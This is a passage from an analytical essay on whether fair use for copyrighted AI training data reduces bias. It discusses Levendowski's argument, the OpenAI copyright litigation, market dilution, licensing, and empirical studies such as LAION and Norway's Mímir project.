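The largest dispute, a group of suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by authors, *The New York Times* and other publishers, is still before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. On 6 November he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither side (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

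Bias is at most a minor issue in these filings. Sag's brief, which supports neither party, does not list Levendowski among its authorities, although he cited the 2018 article three years earlier. Nor does the brief from the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and backs the plaintiffs. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that supports OpenAI, sorted all 56 briefs under headings that Kang reports as transformativeness, market harm, good faith, piracy and the licensing market. Authors Alliance, which published the 2024 zine promoting Levendowski's argument, used its brief to argue against the market dilution theory.

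The US government has also intervened on OpenAI's side. On 1 September 2026 the Department of Justice told Stein that training is highly transformative and that a broad licensing requirement would harm American innovation, competition and national security. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, and Sag, in a commentary, describe the filing's arguments in some detail, but neither mentions bias.

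Sag wants to keep general policy arguments, such as the government's arguments about national interest, out of fair use. He broadly agrees with the filing, but says it would be surprising for a court to cite such reasons openly, and less surprising if they influenced the judge "below the surface". If they did, policy would affect the result whatever the theory, and the argument about bias would be at a disadvantage because, unlike the arguments about national security and American competitiveness, it has no powerful backer.

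### Market dilution and licensing

The fourth factor has changed most since 2018, when Levendowski could argue that training does not substitute for the works it copies. Under the theory of market dilution, the harm comes from the model's output, which floods the market with competing works even when it copies none of the authors' own. For example, readers can buy romance fiction written with a chatbot instead of a novelist's.

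Chhabria set out the market dilution theory in *Kadrey*, although neither side had briefed it. He still ruled for Meta. The Copyright Office has also endorsed the theory, and by the Chamber of Progress's count, at least 44 of the 56 New York briefs discuss it. The Association of American Publishers warned of a flood of AI-generated books, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that the author of *Bridgerton* has no right to stop other people from writing romance novels. The Department of Justice called the theory "deeply flawed". Its lawyers noted that the young Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and argued that under the theory she would have owed him money whenever she published.

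If courts accept dilution, it poses a particular problem for the argument about bias. Chhabria thought AI books would do little damage to famous writers and much more to unknown ones trying to get noticed. Writers whom publishers have tended to overlook are more likely to be unknown. A developer trying to make a dataset more representative would want their books, so the copying that most improves fairness could reduce the sales of the writers most vulnerable to competition from AI.

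Licensing creates a different problem, because courts are more willing to count lost fees against fair use once a real market for licences exists. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit ruled against an oil company whose researchers had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had a workable way to sell permission. In 2018 there was no general trade in AI training rights, but the Copyright Alliance now argues that such a market is robust, citing deals involving the Associated Press, *The New York Times*, Getty Images and the major record labels.

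Sag responds in his brief that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that companies make many deals only to get access or avoid a lawsuit. He also thinks licensing content on the scale of the internet is impossible. That last point is persuasive for a model that trains on billions of works, but much weaker for 10,000 chosen novels, which a well-funded company could probably license. The growth of licensing therefore weakens the case for targeted correction more than the case for copying everything, even though targeted correction has the better claim to reduce bias.

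A poor startup could still argue that it cannot afford even 10,000 licences. The Department of Justice similarly warns that only the largest companies could pay, which would leave them with an oligopoly. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that favours stronger competition, argues instead that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem.

### Levendowski's later articles

Levendowski's own view of fair use has become more critical. In the 2022 article on face surveillance, Levendowski had already argued for using copyright against a harmful kind of AI. In *Fairer Public Benefit in Copyright Law*, Levendowski Tepski argues that fair use itself has protected unfair systems.

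Levendowski Tepski argues that courts credit a technology's benefits and overlook its harms. In her view, judges in the mid-2000s excused AI systems that were biased, coercive or invasive of privacy because the systems were efficient. Turnitin would count as coercive, since schools required students to submit their work through it, and she had relied on the Turnitin ruling herself in 2018. She argues that courts now overlook harms including misinformation, environmental damage and amplified bias, which she considers predictable and preventable.

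Levendowski Tepski doubts that courts or Congress will fix this. By the time a case reaches court the harm has already happened, and Congress is unlikely to agree on a definition of public benefit. Judges and legislators also have no professional duty to understand how technology affects society, whereas lawyers do. The article therefore gives lawyers a five-step method called FAIRR, modelled on the way computer scientists analyse threats to a system:

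1. formalize the purpose of the copying;
2. assess its benefits;
3. identify its harms;
4. reconsider the benefits in light of the harms;
5. report to the client.

A lawyer applying the method to word2vec would record that the toolkit improves search and translation, then ask what happens when a search engine built on it ranks male programmers first. Google might have learned about the stereotypes this way before it released the toolkit, instead of from outside researchers three years later.

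This substantially revises the 2018 position but does not reverse it. Public benefit stays in the analysis, and a developer that does reduce bias can still count that in its favour. But any bias that remains, or that the system makes worse, now counts against fair use. The claim that training on more works leads to fairer AI must be checked for each system, whereas later writers used the 2018 article to build a general defence of training.

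The revision also makes Sag's objection more pressing, since somebody has to weigh surveillance, misinformation and bias against usefulness. Levendowski Tepski avoids part of the difficulty by giving that job to a company's own lawyers, who can do it before the product exists. But their advice isn't binding, so a company whose lawyers predict serious bias in a FAIRR report can keep the report confidential and train the model anyway.

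## Whether more copyrighted training data reduces bias

Levendowski's argument fails if copying more works does not make AI systems fairer, regardless of how judges view it. In 2018 she relied on three versions of the claim that it does, each of which needs different evidence: that more data reduces bias, that more varied data reduces bias, and that works chosen to correct a known fault reduce bias.

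The amount of data a developer adds does not determine whether bias rises or falls. If a developer has a million sentences about programmers and 80% of them use male pronouns, adding another million in which 60% do lowers the overall share to 70%. Adding a million at 80% leaves the share unchanged, and adding a million at 90% raises it to 85%.

Bias also gets harder to correct as collections grow. If the developer started with a billion sentences at 80%, adding a million at 60% would lower the share only to 79.98%. A selection of novels that might have balanced the data behind word2vec would make almost no difference to a large language model, unless the developer repeated them many times or saved them for a later stage of training.

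Even if the balance of the training data changes, the system's output may not change to match. Some image systems exaggerate the gender patterns in their training pictures, according to research that Levendowski cites. Someone also has to decide what proportions the system should aim for. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes as an open question whether searches for "CEO" should show men and women equally or match the actual proportions of chief executives where the user lives. Under the second rule, if 80% of programmers really were men, changing the data to show 70% men would make it less accurate.

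### More data from the web

The research group Fast Forward Labs questioned how much extra data would reduce bias before the *Washington Law Review* had published Levendowski's article. In *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017), the group called the legal analysis persuasive but wrote that the benefits, "though real, are overstated." The group saw no reason why recent textbooks should contain less bias than Wikipedia, which developers were already using. It also traced some bias to legal and social practices, which would have to change too.

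In the example, the textbooks might be another million sentences at 80%. But Fast Forward Labs measured neither source, and two sources can be equally biased overall and still have different gaps. A history textbook might cover suffragists whom Wikipedia's editors missed, so the two together could be better than either alone. Levendowski also conceded that copyrighted works are not neutral, although the word "fix" in her article's title implies a stronger claim.

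The best-known case for doubting that more data reduces bias is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue that a dataset's size does not guarantee its diversity. A larger dataset scraped in the same way has the same skews as a smaller one. The internet over-represents young people and people in rich countries. OpenAI gathered the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links posted on Reddit, where about two thirds of American users were men. Harassment drives some people off large platforms, and developers who filter out pages with sexual words can remove forums where gay and transgender people talk to each other from the data.

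LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en are public datasets that pair images scraped from the web with alt text, the short description that a web page attaches to a picture. The first has about 400 million pairs and the second 2.3 billion. In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of a larger scrape by running 16 million descriptions sampled from the two through a program that scores text as hateful, targeted or aggressive. Hateful content, measured this way, was nearly 12% more common in the larger dataset. Nearly 30% of the larger dataset consists of duplicates, so it also adds less variety than its size implies.

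The researchers then compared models that match pictures to text. The models had the same size and design but were trained on different datasets. For each photograph of a face, the model had to choose between "human being" and seven offensive labels. Models trained on the larger dataset were half as likely to choose "human being". They were twice as likely to choose "criminal" for Black women's faces and five times as likely for Black men's.

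The text scores are crude. A joke that somebody should tell a man to burn his pants scored above 0.5 for aggression. But such mistakes occur in both datasets, so they may not explain the difference between them. The face test is also artificial, since few people would ask a model to choose among those labels, but a fivefold rise in one of the labels is hard to dismiss.

Levendowski's defenders can fairly reply that nobody selected LAION's contents to reduce bias. Its text consists of captions from shops, news sites and pornography, and a developer who added novels and newspapers would get a different dataset. This reply works for the 2018 proposal to choose works carefully, but not for the later argument that developers should be free to copy everything, because LAION is roughly what copying everything produces.

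A comparison of models trained on equally large datasets suggests that a dataset's contents affect bias more than its size does. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) summarises a study of models each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model trained on LAION-400M showed more gender bias but less racial bias than the one trained on a private collection.

For language models, *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports bias tests on a model trained on a new web-scale dataset. The tests included BBQ, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, and Winogender, which checks which pronouns it fills in. The model's biases were similar to those of other popular models such as Llama and Mistral, but it was worse than they were at recognising toxic comments. Developers of these models had huge amounts of copyrighted text, and the models still showed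 stereotypes. But models trained on similar web text would probably score alike, so the result shows little about how a model would do without that text.

Levendowski also wanted more data because it improves performance, but a more accurate model can also be more biased. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 answered 89.5% of BBQ questions correctly, while the next best model answered 48.4% correctly. Yet when the text did not settle the answer, text-davinci-002's answers followed social stereotypes more than any other model's. The models differed in design and training as well as data, so extra data may not have caused the greater bias.

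### Copyrighted works against open ones

None of these experiments tests the 2018 claim directly. A direct test would compare the bias of two models that differ only in whether their training data includes copyrighted works.

For models trained only on old books, Levendowski's example of "queer" answers part of the question without an experiment. The answer is less obvious for Wikipedia. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) found that models trained on web text could produce highly toxic passages even after a harmless opening. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) notes that models trained only on Wikipedia were less toxic in the same research.

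That complicates Levendowski's argument, which used Wikipedia as a main example of biased, low-friction data (BLFD). But Levendowski was describing omissions, which are a different fault from toxicity. A model trained on Wikipedia could produce no toxic text and still lack any information about Stanleyetta Titus. Adding web text might fill that gap but make the model's output more toxic, so whether bias has gone up or down depends on whether the developer measures omissions or toxicity.

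The closest thing to a direct test comes from Norway. In November 2023, rightsholders there demanded payment for the use of their works in AI training, and the government asked the National Library to find out how much those works contribute. The library and two universities built a base collection of about 40 billion words without restricted works, and an extended collection of about 82 billion words that included copyrighted books and newspapers (National Library of Norway, *The Mímir Project*, 2024). They trained one model from scratch on each collection, and two more starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English.

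The researchers compared the models on 28 tasks, grouped into nine skills. The copyrighted works improved overall performance, though by much less for the models that started from Mistral. On the skill called "fairness and truthfulness", the model trained from scratch with copyrighted works ranked higher than the one trained from scratch without them. The account contradicts itself about the two models that started from Mistral, ranking the one without copyrighted works higher in the table but lower in the text. The library says that the overall difference between those two models is very small and may not be statistically significant.

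The better result for models trained from scratch mildly supports Levendowski, but it has several weaknesses. According to the code page for NbAiLab's *mimir-evaluation-suite*, the category combines one test of bias with two of truthfulness, so a model could rank higher by getting more facts right. On the same page, NbAiLab now advises against using the tests in their current state and directs people to an improved version.

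The design also doesn't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its kind. Each of the four models trained on about 160 billion words in total, which meant about four passes through the base collection or two through the extended one. The extended model may have done better because it trained on more distinct text, regardless of who owned it. The base collection also isn't a perfect stand-in for openly licensed works, since the library already had agreements to use some newspapers for language technology.

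A second experiment shows how much the choice of works matters, at least for performance. The researchers further trained the base model on different subsets of copyrighted works. Newspapers alone raised its average score by 6.37%, and nonfiction books with newspapers raised it by 6.52%. Fiction lowered it by 1.40%. Levendowski had expected fiction to help because it is rich in metaphor and sarcasm. The fiction model produced the most varied text but was the worst at grammar and punctuation. The researchers called this the "Jon Fosse paradox" after the Norwegian novelist. The fiction subset was small, so the model went through it more than five times, and this repetition may partly explain the poor results. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues published the project's findings in a 2025 conference paper, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

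Openly licensed data has meanwhile become much more useful. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 kinds of source, including research papers, code, books, encyclopedias and audio transcripts. Two models trained on it performed about as well as Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size trained with similar computing power. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result doesn't show that open text is enough for the best systems of 2026. But it weakens Levendowski's point that newcomers cannot gather enough material without other people's copyrighted works.

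Much of the Common Pile is recent, which also weakens the view that open data consists of old novels and Wikipedia. The dataset may still be unrepresentative, as Sag said of open sources in general, because people who publish research papers and code are not a cross-section of society. The main comparison with Llama measures performance, so it doesn't show how biased the models are. But the dataset makes it practical to run the missing experiment, in which a researcher could train one model on the Common Pile and another on an equal amount of unlicensed text, then run the same bias tests on both.

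### Choosing, filtering and later training

Choosing training data to reduce bias works best when people can count what is missing. In research that Levendowski cites, face recognition systems from Western countries recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, while East Asian systems did the reverse. The most likely explanation is that each group of developers used the faces most available to them, although differences between the developers may also have contributed.

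To test commercial systems that guess a person's gender, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed photographs of men and women with a range of skin tones. They chose pictures of members of parliament, partly because government websites post them under permissive licences. This small collection exposed very high error rates for darker-skinned women. Levendowski correctly notes that copyright influenced their choice of pictures, but the example also shows that carefully selected low-friction data can work, at least for detecting bias.

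Text is harder to balance, because nobody can list all the ways a million books might misrepresent someone. Developers often remove material instead. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that about 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored as toxic on a standard test, and a model that learns to predict such documents learns some of their patterns. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* reports that filtering out undesirable text lowered toxicity in its experiments.

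However, filters can miss harmful content. Birhane and Prabhu (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, found that an image-only filter left some hateful captions in place. Filters can also remove speech from minority groups disproportionately. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, cite research in which toxicity measures flagged such speech twice as often as other content. A developer could therefore copy more widely to include those groups, then lose much of the added material by running a toxicity filter.

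After a language model has learned from its main collection, companies also train it further, typically on a much smaller set of examples of how to behave. This stage suits targeted correction because a few thousand examples are not mixed in with billions of others. The Norwegian researchers used only 5,000 instructions with sample answers, and all four of their main models improved. The gaps between the models remained, though, so the later training did not make up for what the main collection lacked.

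Later correction can also go too far. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of historical soldiers and politicians who had almost all been white men. Anthis and colleagues point out that outsiders couldn't tell which stage had gone wrong because they lacked information about how the system generated the images. The 2018 article described the same secrecy problem, which wider permission to copy would not solve.

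Targeted correction does not always depend on fair use, either. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright protected material* (2026), a licence for press publications, allows Norway's National Library to train language models on the texts and expressly covers later training to "avoid bias". A national library has more bargaining power than a startup, but the agreement shows that rightsholders will sometimes license works for the purpose Levendowski had in mind.

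Any claim that a dataset has reduced bias depends on the test used. Anthis and colleagues argue that a model with no measured disparity on BBQ or similar tests would still not be fair, since a general-purpose system has too many uses and users for one test to cover. Truong and colleagues add that different measures of the same bias can contradict each other. A developer can still show that a hiring tool no longer ranks women lower for the same job, but this is much narrower than claiming that a dataset has made AI fairer.

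### When being included does harm

All these experiments are based on the assumption that people are better off when an AI system represents them accurately. Nabil Hassein rejected that assumption in the 2017 essay *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition*, arguing that greater accuracy gives more power to the police and border agencies that use face recognition. Levendowski summarises Hassein's wider concern as "data colonization", meaning that companies take works by marginalised people to diversify their datasets. The scholar Simone Browne similarly called for a "politics of refusal" towards face recognition.

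Inaccurate systems hurt people too. Levendowski describes a Boston man who lost his driving licence because a system wrongly matched him to a fraudster, and a Taiwanese engineering student who could not renew a passport online because the software classified the student's eyes as closed. More varied faces in the training data might have prevented both errors. Hassein could reply that the licensing agency should not have been scanning faces at all, but that reply is much less convincing for the passport software, which only had to check that a photograph was usable.

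The difference between those cases resembles Levendowski's 2018 distinction between detecting that a picture contains a face and recognising whose face it is. Levendowski accepted that recognition raises problems that copyright law may not fully handle, and wrote that developers must find works they can use ethically. The 2018 article therefore does not claim that every system should have better data. But fair use would make the data available for both purposes, and Levendowski proposed no legal rule that would allow one and stop the other.

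Anna Lauren Hoffmann's objection applies beyond face recognition. In *Terms of Inclusion* (2021), Hoffmann argued that promises to include more people can leave power with those who already build and control the technology. They decide who is included in a dataset and for what purpose. Fair use makes this worse in one respect, because it lets developers copy work without permission, so the writers whose work would do most to balance a dataset would have no right to refuse.

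Requiring permission would only partly solve that problem, because only the copyright owner has the right to refuse. The transgender YouTubers whose videos a researcher used had generally filmed themselves, so a licensing rule could have protected them. It would not protect a person in somebody else's photograph, and a novelist who had signed the rights over to a publisher would depend on the publisher to refuse.
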